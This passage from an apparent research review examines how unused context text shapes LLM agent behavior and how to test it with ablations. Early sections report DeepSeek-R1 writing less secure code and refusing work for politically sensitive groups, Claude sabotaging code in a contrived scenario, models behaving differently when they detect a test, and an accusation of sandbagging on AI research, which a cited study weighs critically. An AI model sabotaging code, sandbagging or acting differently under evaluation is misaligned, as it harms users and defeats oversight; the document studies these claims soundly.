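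An increase of 8.2 points could also arise by chance. Each combination had 250 responses. If the baseline also rests on 250, a single comparison would show a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 3% of the time by chance. With some 120 combinations compared with the baseline, one or two would probably show such an increase even if none of the phrases had any effect. The broader finding on Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong is less likely to be due to chance, because each of them presumably appears in many combinations, but the company doesn't give the rates behind that finding.

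A language model also did the scoring. It identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of the 85 responses that a person checked. That is accurate enough to compare averages if the errors are evenly spread, but they may not be. Code written for a Uyghur organization will often contain the word "Uyghur" in a page title or a comment, and that word could affect the judging model's scores. Removing such words from the code before scoring would have been an easy precaution.

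In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete website with several of the sensitive terms in the request. DeepSeek-R1 built a working site with a sign-up form and an administration page, but left out session management and authentication, so anyone could open the administration page and see the users' data. The site had severe flaws every time the researchers repeated the request, and 35% of the versions stored passwords with weak hashing or none. A site requested for a football fan club had much milder flaws. However, the two sites differ in more than their politics, and the researchers report no matching percentage for the football site.

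DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some of these cases, it planned the full program in its reasoning and then refused in one line. There is no technical reason for these refusals either, but users can see them, while a missing password check may go unnoticed for months. CrowdStrike suspects a side effect of training the model to comply with Chinese content rules, but concedes that it lacks the information to tell.

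Claude Sonnet 4 did not show a comparable bias in a smaller test. *When does Claude sabotage code?*, a research note from the MATS training program, examined whether the model writes worse code for companies it "dislikes." In realistic settings with only subtle information about the company, code quality did not correlate with the model's preferences among companies. The same model frequently sabotaged code in a contrived scenario that gave it conflicting goals. The note tested a different model with a milder cue, so it isn't a failed replication of the DeepSeek result, but it is a reason not to assume that every coding agent writes worse code for certain customers.

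### Signs of a test

Some metadata suggests that nobody will use the work, such as a folder called "eval" or a customer database full of people named John Doe. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two sources of this suspicion. One is the task itself, because an agent that knows something about how companies use it could reasonably doubt that anyone has put it in charge of something very dangerous. The other is the environment, which includes the user's messages and the results of tool calls. Testers can make the environment more realistic, but they may be unable to disguise the task.

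Being in a test is seldom a legitimate reason for an agent to behave differently, since a safety test is meant to find out what the model does when it isn't being tested. There are small exceptions: for example, an agent that can see a database is fake has less reason to hesitate before deleting it. But it has no good reason to be more honest with a tester than with a customer.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes the mixed evidence on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) raised and lowered models' awareness of being tested by intervening on their internal activations. This changed safety-relevant behavior, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing remarks about being tested in a model's reasoning changed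 how often it took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues (2026) did much the same with open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) report that models that mention being tested often behave more safely, but this correlation may arise because the safe choice is obvious in situations that look like tests.

These interventions act on the model's awareness of a test and leave out the step before it, where a stray cue in the context makes the model aware. Suppose a folder called "eval" raises the chance that an agent recognizes a test from 20% to 50%, and that recognition lowers its rate of covert actions by 10 percentage points. If the folder name works only through recognition, its presence effect is then

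(0.50 − 0.20) × (−10) = −3 points

An effect of that size would take thousands of runs to detect, even if awareness itself matters a good deal.

It is also hard to tell when a model has recognized a test, because it may not mention this in its reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to put a marker in its output when it classifies a prompt as a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The trained model can still infer from cues in the prompt whether it is being tested, nearly as well as before the training. Researchers could use it to try cues one at a time, but it can't show how often ordinary models react to them.

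### What the code is for

The best-known recent experiment on metadata began after Pietro Schirano, who runs the company MagicPath, wrote on X in late November 2026 that Claude models "will try to sabotage the work at every stage" when the work is AI research. Another user announced a replication that compared training curves from Claude with curves from a Gemini model. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied that the company hadn't trained Claude to sabotage anything. Some of the evidence came from Claude's own confessions, which are weak evidence. Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, pointed out that a model will nearly always apologize after a long and disappointing session, even for good decisions (quoted in KIberblick's *Claude-Sabotage*, 2026).

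Du's *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026) used a more controlled design, keeping the model and the task the same and changing only what the prompt said about how the code would be used. The agent was Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5. Its main task was to write GPU kernels, low-level programs that run on graphics processors, to speed up parts of neural networks. A kernel passed if it compiled, gave correct results on new inputs and ran faster than the standard PyTorch version.

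Each session began with one of three prompts. The first contained only the task. The second added a statement that the agent's code would become training data for a new model. The third contained both of these and a statement that no human would review the output. Du also used the three versions with a second task, in which the agent had to repair a planted bug in the training of nanoGPT, a small language model.

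The study has 295 sessions in all, according to KIberblick. The table compares the full description, unreviewed training data, with the task alone.

| Experiment | Quality of the work | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| First kernel run, 8 network designs | Pass rate fell from 0.92 to 0.69 | Up by 42% to 62%, depending on the measure |
| Larger kernel rerun, 36 designs | Pass rate 7% lower (95% interval: 25% lower to 11% higher) | More turns |
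| nanoGPT repair, 81 sessions | Same fix in every session | 5.7 turns instead of 4.8, in the same time |

The first row gives Schirano only weak support. The agent succeeded a quarter less often when it believed it was helping to train another model, but the difference shrank to 7% in a rerun with more network designs, and the interval around it includes zero. In that rerun, the agent also did worse when told only about the training data than when also told that nobody would check. If the agent were holding back on purpose, the promise of no review should have made it do worse.

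Sessions in the first kernel run had a 20-minute limit, which may explain part of the lower pass rate. According to KIberblick, 5% of the sessions with the task alone reached the limit, compared with 39% of those with the full description. A session cut off before saving a kernel can't pass, so extra effort could have lowered the pass rate by itself. Five of the seven interrupted sessions that had saved a kernel did pass. The larger rerun doesn't rule out a real loss of quality, since its interval extends to a pass rate 25% lower.

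The extra effort is the more robust result, but its size depends on the task. On the nanoGPT task, the agent took less than one additional turn per session, and the median session lasted 91 to 92 seconds with every prompt. That task was also too easy to reveal a loss of quality, because the agent found the fix in every session.

Du argues that the pattern doesn't fit sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, because the agent did more work. That reading is reasonable but not conclusive, since an agent could also hinder a project by being slow, and the user pays for the additional turns. Whether the slowness is a fault depends on what the agent did with the time. If it checked its code more thoroughly, the metadata gave it a good reason. A careful contractor would also test a program again after learning that nobody would review it and that a new model would learn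 from it. If the agent hesitated because it was helping to build another model, the delay didn't benefit the user. Du considers extra checking possible and leaves the cause open.

The three prompts can't settle this either, because any that mention the lack of review also mention model training. A Hacker News reader asked whether the effect would appear in work unrelated to AI if the agent learned only that no one would check the result. If it did, the agent would be reacting to the lack of review and not to the competition between models.

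Comments in the checking script for the first kernel run also described the purpose of the study, which could have shown the agent that it was being tested. The comments were the same under every prompt, so they can't explain the difference by themselves, but an agent that had seen them might have reacted more strongly to the descriptions. All of Du's sessions used Opus 5.5, so the study leaves out Claude Fable 5.2, the model that matters most to the accusation. KIberblick notes that Anthropic deliberately limited that model's AI research abilities in training.

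## Why unused text might reach a decision

Most of the experiments so far show that loaded text can change what a model does without showing why. Five explanations are worth comparing, because they make different predictions:

- More tokens alone impair the model. Any filler of the same length should then do about the same harm, and the harm should grow with length.
- Similar pieces of text compete. The harm should then depend on how closely the extra text resembles what the model needs, and neutral text of the same length should do little.
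- The model infers something from the fact that the text is there, for example that it must be relevant or that it marks the limits of the job. The change should then go the way a reader would infer, and an explicit correction should weaken it.
- Naming an option makes the model more likely to choose it. Criticism of the option, or even a ban on it, should then work in its favor.
- Words carry their associations into unrelated answers. The output should then drift towards the meaning of the extra words, even where they have no bearing on the question.

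None of the five fits all the findings. Length explains less than one might expect, at least for agents with many skills.

### What attention makes possible

A transformer writes one token at a time. Before each new token, its attention heads give every earlier token a score, s, for how well it matches the current position. They then turn the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight on token i = e^(s_i) / (sum of e^(s_j) over all tokens j)

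Each head adds up the information from all the tokens in proportion to these weights. In standard attention no weight is exactly zero, so the description of a tool that the agent never calls still contributes a little to every later step.

The formula also suggests why a long context might do little harm. Suppose the one relevant token has a score of 10 and 1,000 irrelevant tokens each have a score of 0. Since e^10 is about 22,000, the relevant token gets about 96% of the weight. If one irrelevant token also scored 10, the relevant token's share would fall to about 49%.

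But the attention formula doesn't determine the scores, and a token's attention weight doesn't determine how later layers use its information. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked Qwen2.5-7B to complete phrases without using a particular word, such as naming the capital of France without "Paris". The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of the cases where it broke the rule and 93% of the cases where it kept it. Unused text can influence a decision through attention, but the size and direction of that influence have to be measured in experiments.

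### A thousand irrelevant skills

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, compared the effects of context length and content on agents. They used 82 tasks, each with the skills it needs and a program that checks the result. They installed up to 1,000 additional skills, drawn from a public skill market without regard to the task, and recorded which skills the agents opened. Three open-weight models, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, ran every task three times.

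With no extra skills, the agents opened no skill in 9.3% of runs. With 1,000 extra skills, this rose to 51.6%, and the share of needed skills that the agents opened fell from 73.6% to 27.4%. They rarely opened irrelevant skills, so nearly all of the added text was loaded but not used. The share of tasks solved within three attempts fell less, from 51.6% to 38.6%, because a strong model can sometimes solve a task without the skill. In a smaller check on 37 tasks, the share of needed skills that Claude Opus 4.6 opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9%, but its success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%.

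The models could still recognize the right skills. The three open-weight models picked 73.9% of the needed skills when they were given the full list and asked only to choose from it, without doing the task.

The list of 1,000 skills is roughly 36,000 tokens long, so length was an obvious possible cause. To test this, the researchers replaced the name, description and file location of every irrelevant skill with placeholders of about the same length, and left the needed skills readable. They did this on ten of the tasks, again with three runs per model.

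| Condition (ten tasks) | Runs with no skill opened | Needed skills opened |
|---|---|---|
| No extra skills | 5.6% | 73.5% |
| 1,000 irrelevant skills | 62.2% | 18.6% |
| 1,000 placeholders | 23.6% | 63.9% |
| 1,000 irrelevant skills, with an instruction to consider skills first | 15.7% | 44.6% |

Length does not seem to be the main cause. When placeholders replaced the real descriptions, the agents went back to opening most of the needed skills, although their context was about as long as before. Length could still account for part of the problem, because the share of runs with no skill opened had risen by 57 points, and 18 of those points remained with the placeholders.

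Besides removing meaning, the placeholders also made the readable skill stand out among a thousand masked ones, and an agent might find it for that reason alone. Tests that masked one field at a time do little to rule this out. Masking only the descriptions cut the share of runs with no skill opened from 60.0% to 23.3%, about as much as masking everything, which suggests that the descriptions matter most. But masking only the names cut it to 40.0%, and masking only the locations cut it to 36.7%, with every description still in place. Each field may interfere separately, or the agent may skip any entry with a visible mask. There were only 30 runs of each kind, so the gap between 23.3% and 36.7% is four runs. A better control would replace the descriptions with readable text that offers the agent nothing to do.

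The last row of the table also counts against length as the explanation, since the long list stayed in place and only the instruction was new. With that instruction, the agents went without a skill in fewer runs than they did with the placeholders, but they also opened fewer of the needed skills. In their first response, they planned to use 39.9% of the needed skills, while the same models picked 70.6% from nearly the same text when choosing was their only job. Liu and colleagues conclude that choosing skills interferes with starting the task. They suggest that each description acts as a small instruction to open the skill if a certain situation arises, and that the agent has to keep track of these instructions while it works. This is their interpretation of the agents' behavior, and they didn't measure anything inside the models.

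### Other evidence for competition

*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (Lee and Son, 2026) tested whether models could find the one sentence with a spelling or spacing mistake in a list of Korean sentences. When the list grew from 4 sentences to 100, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the harder version fell from 98.8% to 85.7%, and EXAONE 4.0's fell from 81.2% to 14.0%. Tests with padding and matched lengths suggest that the main difficulty was ranking so many similar candidates. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), models processed many short items in one prompt. Adding filler such as "The sky is blue" more than doubled the length of each item but hardly changed the success rate.

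*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites two studies in which models made more mistakes in tool calls as the catalog grew or as it gained similar tools.

Text may compete for a model's attention even when the model rejects what the text suggests. In *When More Data Is Not Enough* (2026), a model recommended products for a bedroom with various pieces of business news in its context. News about summer candles sometimes affected its search, but candles almost never reached the final recommendations. The recommendations still got slightly worse, by 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper attributes this to the candles displacing attention from more useful products.

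### Where length alone seemed to do harm

The best-known evidence that length itself has an effect comes from Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems and put filler between the question and the information needed to answer it. With 30,000 tokens of essays in between, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the problem word for word in 97% of cases, but its accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell by 24.2%.

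To remove the distraction, the researchers replaced the essays with blank spaces, and then hid the filler from the model's attention while keeping the information and the question the same distance apart. Hidden text can't draw attention away from the information or suggest anything to the model, so in principle only length could still affect accuracy. With 30,000 hidden tokens, Llama's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 41.7% on MMLU and from 57.3% to 7.3% on programming problems. Mistral 7B's fell by between 7.9 and 34 points, depending on the task.

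Closed models, which the researchers could test only with blank spaces, mostly did better. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 improved on arithmetic word problems.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) casts doubt on the hidden-filler method. Liu, who didn't take part in the skill study, repeated the method and found similar losses on MMLU. Liu then used it on a simpler task, finding a four-digit code in a long context, and added a condition with the same neutral filler left visible. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code 96% to 99% of the time with visible filler but only 48% to 54% of the time with hidden filler, so hiding the text caused the drop. Liu's explanation is that hiding text leaves long gaps in the numbering of positions, and models never encounter such gaps in training.

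Blank spaces are also a poor way to test the effect of length. When Liu added about 4,000 tokens to MMLU questions, the same model's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 57.5% with neutral text and to 36.0% with spaces. Length may still harm reasoning in longer contexts, since Liu didn't test visible neutral text beyond that length on MMLU, and finding a code is easier than reasoning.

Liu's evidence for competition is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When statements in the same format replaced the neutral text, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. At these lengths, the replacement text always included statements that gave a different code for the same key word. Nothing marked which code was right, so a person would also have had to guess. In contexts of up to about 2,000 tokens, statements in the same format about a different key word made almost no difference. Irrelevant skills are more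 like these statements than the contradictory ones, so this experiment doesn't explain why agents stopped opening skills.

### Less checking with more text in context

The length of unused text may also affect how long a model reasons. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put passages from Shakespeare's plays before math and science problems. On graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-120b wrote 66% fewer reasoning tokens with the passages than without them, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote 16% fewer and lost no accuracy. In the reasoning traces the researchers read, the models wrote briefly that the passage was irrelevant and then continued.

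A further experiment links the shorter reasoning directly to the added text. The researchers took nearly finished reasoning from Qwen3-32B, cut off the last 64 tokens, and had the model continue from the same point with different amounts of irrelevant text before the problem. It finished reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no added text, 26% with 128 tokens and 46% with 16,000. With added text, it also made less use of words such as "wait" and "maybe", which tend to come before rechecking an answer.

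This resembles Yin's finding that an agent stopped making redundant inspections after an exchange about penguins. But that exchange was only a few words long, so its length can hardly explain the change. Rodionov and colleagues also found that most models reasoned less when an unrelated problem and its solution came earlier in the conversation. That setup is closer to Yin's, and the result suggests that an earlier exchange can reduce checking for reasons other than its length.

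Length also can't explain why reports of failures and reports of successes pushed models' decisions in opposite directions.

### What a model may infer from text being there

People usually assume that what someone tells them is relevant. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) summarizes two accounts of this assumption. The philosopher Paul Grice included relevance among the rules of cooperative conversation, and Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson argued that listeners presume a message is worth the effort of processing. A model trained on human writing may likewise treat the text in its context as relevant. This often works when a person chose the text for the task. But a harness loads the same tool specifications and skill descriptions for every task, so their presence is weak evidence about the task at hand.

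The best evidence for this explanation is that some models acted as if they could only answer questions within the scope of a tool they didn't need, and recovered most of the lost answers when told that the tool didn't limit them. Models were also less ready to refuse harmful requests when tools were present. This might have a similar cause if tools suggest that someone expects the model to act, although that comparison included a direct order to act. One tool specification is also too short for length to be a likely cause.

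This kind of inference explains the skill experiment less well. An agent that assumed every loaded description was relevant should have opened many of the irrelevant skills, but the agents hardly opened any. It is also unclear what a model could infer from invented words, which changed answers to individual questions too.

### Naming an option

If naming a product makes models more likely to choose it, that would explain why criticizing the product can have this effect. Rana tested the same idea with 2,500 prompts, each with one natural one-word answer, by measuring how likely the model was to give that word before and after being told not to use it. The instruction made the word more likely in 27% of the cases where the model broke the rule and 13% of the cases where it followed it. Usually the instruction made the word less likely, and most violations occurred because this reduction was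 too small. Naming an option can therefore make it more likely, but that wasn't the main reason this model broke the rule.

A model can also avoid a banned word while its writing still reflects the idea. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), models mostly avoided a forbidden word, but their text was closer to it in meaning than when the prompt didn't mention the word. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that the pull towards a forbidden concept grew stronger when longer or related text followed the ban, while repetition helped to suppress it.

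Models differ here as well. According to *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), repeating a statement made Qwen2.5-7B rate it as more true but had no significant effect on GPT-5-nano. In the skill experiment, naming 1,000 irrelevant skills in the context did not make agents open them much.

### Semantic leakage

When the prompt is "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continues with "school bus driver." Asked for a recipe to make in a blue pan, it suggests blueberry pancakes. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) call this semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* They wrote 109 prompts that contain an unrelated concept, and paired each with a control prompt that leaves it out. For example, "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" is paired with "His favorite food is". A program scores this pair 1 if the answer to the koala prompt is closer in meaning to koalas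 than the control answer is, 0 if it is further away, and 0.5 for a tie. The Leak-Rate is the average over all pairs, and a model with no leakage should score about 50%.

All 13 models scored above that, between 67% and 78% on one of the three measures of similarity. When two people judged answers from Llama 3 70B without knowing the purpose of the study, the rate was 66.7%. Versions of Llama trained to follow instructions leaked more than the base versions. The score counts how often an answer moves towards the concept but not how far, so it doesn't measure how strong the association is.

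Some of this could happen because the models infer that the text is relevant. A person told about koalas and then asked about food might also look for a connection. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested this by attributing the concept to one person and asking about another. Leakage barely changed and stayed above chance in every model. The models were therefore probably not just drawing conclusions about the person, although they may still have treated two neighboring sentences as connected.

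It isn't clear whether stronger models leak less. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) cites a study in which larger models leaked more, while *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) found less leakage in larger Llama base models. Gonen and colleagues' prompts are mostly open-ended completions, where an answer about eucalyptus leaves is odd but harmless. There is much less evidence that associations change an agent's work. The word "revised" in skill descriptions may have had this effect in the customs-duty case, but Tank and Nama ran no controlled test of it.

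### Matching the explanations to the findings

No study has yet shown that these effects share a common cause. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether even the effects in their own experiments do. The explanations also overlap. For example, a description could compete with a needed skill because the model treats the description as relevant.

| Explanation | Findings it fits | Findings it doesn't fit |
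|---|---|---|
| More tokens alone | Shorter reasoning after passages from Shakespeare | Recovery of skill use with placeholders; opposite shifts after reports of failures and successes |
| Competition between similar texts | Fewer needed skills opened among 1,000 others; errors with 100 similar sentences | Answers lost when a single unneeded tool is available |
| Inference from the text's presence | Treating a tool's scope as a limit; recovery after a clarifying instruction | Irrelevant skills left unopened; changes caused by invented words |
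| Naming an option | Criticism that promotes a product; bans that make a word more likely | Irrelevant skills left unopened; no effect of repetition in GPT-5-nano |
| Word associations | Semantic leakage; possibly the customs-duty case | Fewer inspections after a remark about penguins |

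## Measuring influence by removing text and running the agent again

In an ablation, the experimenter runs an agent on the same tasks with and without a piece of text and compares how often each decision or result occurs. Asking the agent what it used is no substitute. In *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026) had models solve logic problems and then asked which skills they had used. The models claimed to have used the skill in 95% of 3,600 runs, but removing it changed the answer in only 34%. Removal was no more likely to change the answer when the model claimed to have used the skill.

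Four things can make an ablation misleading. An agent's behavior varies from run to run. Removing text also shortens the context. An item's influence can depend on the other items around it. Finally, experimenters sometimes look only at the runs in which the agent did not act on the item, and those runs are not a fair sample.

### Differences between identical runs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on 500 programming tasks, testing each of twelve combinations of model, harness and sampling setting ten times. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The variation persisted at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always choose its most likely next token, because rounding and the way servers group requests still affect the output. Two runs usually diverged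 within the first few percent of their tokens, and every later step then built on a different history.

Results on individual tasks vary more between runs than the total does. In *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests agents on web development, two conditions differed only in the feedback the agent received after a failed first attempt. The first attempts should have had the same results, but 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) succeeded on the first attempt in one condition and failed in the other. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) reports similar variation in a system that ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. The tests removed components that run after the ranking and cannot affect it, but accuracy still changed by 1 to 2.5 points in some comparisons because each test ran the ranking model again.

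Repeated runs help show whether a difference between configurations is due to chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports that one configuration initially led another by 0.054 on a small group of tasks, mostly because it was ahead by 0.300 on a single task. After three runs of each configuration, the lead was 0.0035, and the difference on that task was zero.

Getting a clear answer can take many runs. For the accounting office's agent, the measured effect of the invoice-check description was 18 points. With 100 runs with the description and 100 without it, the 95% confidence interval extends about 11 points either way, so the description very probably had an influence, but its size is uncertain. With ten runs of each kind and the same rates, the margin would be 35 points, too wide to tell whether the description had any influence.

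Using the same tasks on both sides also reduces the uncertainty. If each task has a score with the item and a score without it, then

variance of the average difference = (variance with + variance without − 2 × covariance) / number of tasks

Tasks that are hard with the item are usually hard without it too, so the paired results have positive covariance, which reduces the variance of their difference. The comparison works only if both runs start from the same state. Jarmak had to reject one of her designs because one condition altered the repository before the agent received it. Repeating runs is no substitute for adding tasks, because repeats only make the result more certain for the tasks already chosen.

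### An exact test for ten gains and two regressions

When each task either succeeds or fails, the usual test for paired results is McNemar's. It uses only the tasks whose results differ between the two conditions and checks whether they changed in one direction more often than chance would explain. If the item doesn't affect the chance of success on any task, a changed task is equally likely to be a gain or a regression, even when results vary from run to run.

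Tank and Nama applied the test to Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 94 Treasury questions. One skill library produced 10 gains and 2 regressions. The chance of at most 2 regressions among 12 changed tasks is

(1 + 12 + 66) / 2¹² = 79 / 4,096 ≈ 0.019

The three numbers in the bracket count the ways to get zero, one or two regressions. Because a library could also do harm, the test doubles the result to include equally lopsided splits in the other direction, giving p = 0.039. Taken alone, this is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

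But this comparison was one of 18. If none of the libraries had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would fall below a 0.05 threshold could be as high as 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.0028. Equivalently, it multiplies the p-value by 18, which raises 0.039 to 0.69. With 12 changed tasks, only a split of 12 to 0 would meet the corrected threshold, since even 11 to 1 gives p = 0.006. The correction is strict, and the library may still have helped. An experimenter who names one main comparison in advance doesn't need to correct for the others when testing it.

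McNemar's test can miss presence effects because it detects only a net change. If 20 tasks improve and 20 get worse, p = 1 whether the item did nothing or helped on some tasks and harmed others. To tell these apart, the experimenter needs to know how many tasks change when nothing is added. GPT-5.4-mini's spreadsheet results changed on about 14% of tasks when skills were installed, not far above the 11.5% in *WatchPoint* with nothing changed. *WatchPoint* used different tasks and a different model, so the proper comparison would be a second run of the spreadsheet tasks without skills.

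### Placeholders of equal length

Deleting a skill also shortens the prompt. To control for this, an experimenter can add a third condition that replaces the skill with irrelevant text of the same length, like the placebo skills in *SkillCenter*.

In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, Huang (2026) used this method on 56 data tasks with nine model configurations. A model wrote one skill for each of four kinds of work, such as cleaning data or writing database queries. The placeholder was a skill about setting up office supplies, with the same layout as the real skill and a token count within 1% of it. Each model attempted each task three times per condition, and the majority result counted.

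The models solved 68.3% of the tasks with no skill, 67.5% with the relevant skill and 66.9% with the office-supply placeholder. The relevant skill did 0.6 points better than the placeholder, with an interval from 2.2 points worse to 3.4 better. So the generated guidance had no measurable benefit, and harm from its length wasn't cancelling out a large one. The comparison has limited sensitivity, though, because only 17 of the 56 tasks had a success rate between 30% and 80% without a skill, and the others left little room for change in at least one direction.

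Huang warns that unrelated instructions can also change a model's behavior, so the office-supply text isn't a harmless placebo. This makes the comparison between the placeholder and no skill useful for studying irrelevant text. The office-supply skill changed 35 of 504 results, 14 for the better and 21 for the worse. The net loss of 1.4 percentage points could be due to chance. The models received the whole skill in a single prompt and had no tools, so an agent working over many steps might react differently.

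No placeholder for the removed text is fully neutral, whether it consists of invented words, masks or readable instructions, so using several different ones is safer than using one. If they all have about the same effect, length is a plausible cause, and if their effects differ, their content matters.

### Swapping names and contents

Replacing an item with a placeholder can show that its content matters, but not which part. To test this, Hu and colleagues exchanged parts of skills. In each of their 300 logic problems, the model must decide whether a statement about made-up creatures follows from a set of rules. The correct skill, Forward Chaining, gives a procedure for applying the rules one step at a time. In a name swap, the model receives this procedure under the name of another skill, Contradiction Checking. In a content swap, it receives the Contradiction Checking procedure under the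 name Forward Chaining. Other conditions reword the correct procedure, add a false rule to it, or supply a skill for a different kind of task.

The correct skill raised accuracy substantially in three of the twelve models. The table shows their accuracy without a skill and the change in percentage points under four conditions.

| Model | No skill | Correct skill | Name swap | Content swap | Irrelevant skill |
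|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29% | +52 | +50 | −1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 39% | +49 | +43 | +7 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57% | +17 | +16 | +1 | +1 |

The improvement depended on the procedure, not the name. Rewording the procedure preserved most of the improvement, so the exact wording mattered little. In the other nine models, the correct skill changed accuracy by at most 5 points, so there was little effect to investigate with the swaps.

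Many answers can change even when the average barely does. With the content swap, Qwen2.5 7B corrected 42 answers but got 46 wrong that had been right, for a net change of about one point. Hu and colleagues take such cases as evidence that skills have opposing effects that cancel out. But they generated the answers without a skill only once and reused them for every comparison, so they can't tell how many of the 88 changes would have occurred anyway.

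The models received the full text of each skill, so these swaps measure the effect of reading it. The same method would work for descriptions of skills that an agent never opens. In the customs-duty case, an experimenter could remove the word "revised" from the skill descriptions, put it into an unrelated description, and run the question many times with each version. If the agent's choice of figure changed when the word was removed or moved, that would be much better evidence of the word's influence than finding it in the descriptions after a run.

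### Why it misleads to keep only the runs without invocation

A skill's description affects whether the agent opens the skill, so discarding the runs in which the agent opened it doesn't isolate the description's influence.

In the accounting office, the agent looked through the invoices first in 12% of runs without the description, 30% with the description alone and 55% with the body available as well. Suppose the last 100 runs break down like this:

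| Runs with the body available | Number | Agent looks through the invoices first |
|---|---|---|
| Skill opened | 50 | 50 |
| Skill not opened | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 55 |

The description led the agent towards checking in 30 runs. An experimenter who keeps only the second row discards 25 of them, because in those runs the agent went on to open a skill about checking. The rate in the remaining runs is 5 in 50, or 10%, which is close to the 12% rate without the description, so the description wrongly appears to have had no influence.

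The error can also create an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose the description has no influence, so the agent is still inclined to check in 12 of 100 runs. If it opens the skill in 10 of those 12 runs and in no others, the filter leaves 2 checks in 90 runs, and the description seems to have reduced checking from 12% to about 2%.

Lee and colleagues plan to include runs in every comparison even when the agent opens an irrelevant skill. Excluding those runs could bias the result if the change under test makes the agent less likely to open the right skill.

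Jarmak recommends filtering out tasks in which the agent never calls the tool being tested. In her comparison of agents with and without a search tool, an agent worked on one candidate task for 41 turns without calling the tool. She dropped the task, reasoning that both sides had effectively received the same treatment. This filter is reasonable for measuring the value of a tool's results, especially if a pilot run decides which tasks to drop, but using it means assuming that an uncalled tool has no influence. It would have removed most of the questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got wrong only when an unneeded tool was available.

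### Three conditions for skills

Instead of sorting runs afterwards, the experimenter can decide in advance what the agent is able to open, as in the three conditions that Tank and Nama recommend. With descriptions only as the middle condition, there are three comparisons to make:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Descriptions only, minus no skills | The presence of the descriptions |
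| Descriptions with bodies, minus descriptions only | The availability of the bodies |
| Descriptions with bodies, minus no skills | Both together |

The experimenter should count every run, including those in which the agent tries to open a skill in the middle condition. Returning an empty body for that skill would disturb the run less than an error message, which would add new text to the context and might send the agent looking for the missing file. The experimenter should also record these attempts, since they show how often the description led the agent to try a skill.

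Tank and Nama point out that a common kind of ablation can't replace the middle condition. It stops the agent from retrieving a skill but leaves the skill's name and description in the context on both sides of the comparison, so it can't measure their influence.

*SkillBuffBench* (2026) also compares three conditions, but for a different purpose. The agent works with no skill, with skills that a person picked for the task, or with a whole library from which the harness selects. The benchmark attributes the difference between the last two conditions to the agent failing to find the right skill or choosing a wrong one. Any influence of unopened descriptions would also be part of that difference, and no condition isolates it.

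### Items that act together

Removing one item at a time can miss an influence. Suppose the accounting office installs a second skill whose description also mentions checking totals, and either description alone is enough to make the agent look through the invoices 30% of the time. Removing only the first or only the second leaves the rate at 30%, so neither seems to have an effect, although removing both would lower the rate to 12%.

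The reverse also happens. *Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule about verifying results that is harmless by itself but harmful when another rule already requires the same check. An ablation therefore measures an item's influence in one context. Testing every combination would remove this limitation, but 20 skills have more than a million combinations.

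### ASSAY's random masks

Wang and colleagues' method, ASSAY, removes many randomly chosen skills at once. They tested it mainly on AppWorld, a simulation of nine consumer apps, such as email, shopping and payment apps, in which an agent carries out requests by writing code. The skills are short rules that a model extracted from earlier attempts, and GPT-5.1's library has 103 of them.

1. **Draw random masks.** A mask is a selection of skills to leave in the context. ASSAY draws 12, and includes each skill in each mask with a probability of 0.4, independently of the others.
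2. **Run the agent.** With each mask, the agent attempts the same 15 development tasks, which are separate from the tasks in the final test.
3. **Score each skill on each task.** The score is the agent's success rate in the runs with the skill minus its success rate in the runs without it.

In symbols, let n₊ be the number of runs of a task with the skill and n₋ the number without it. Each outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

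score = (sum of outcomes with the skill) / n₊ − (sum of outcomes without it) / n₋

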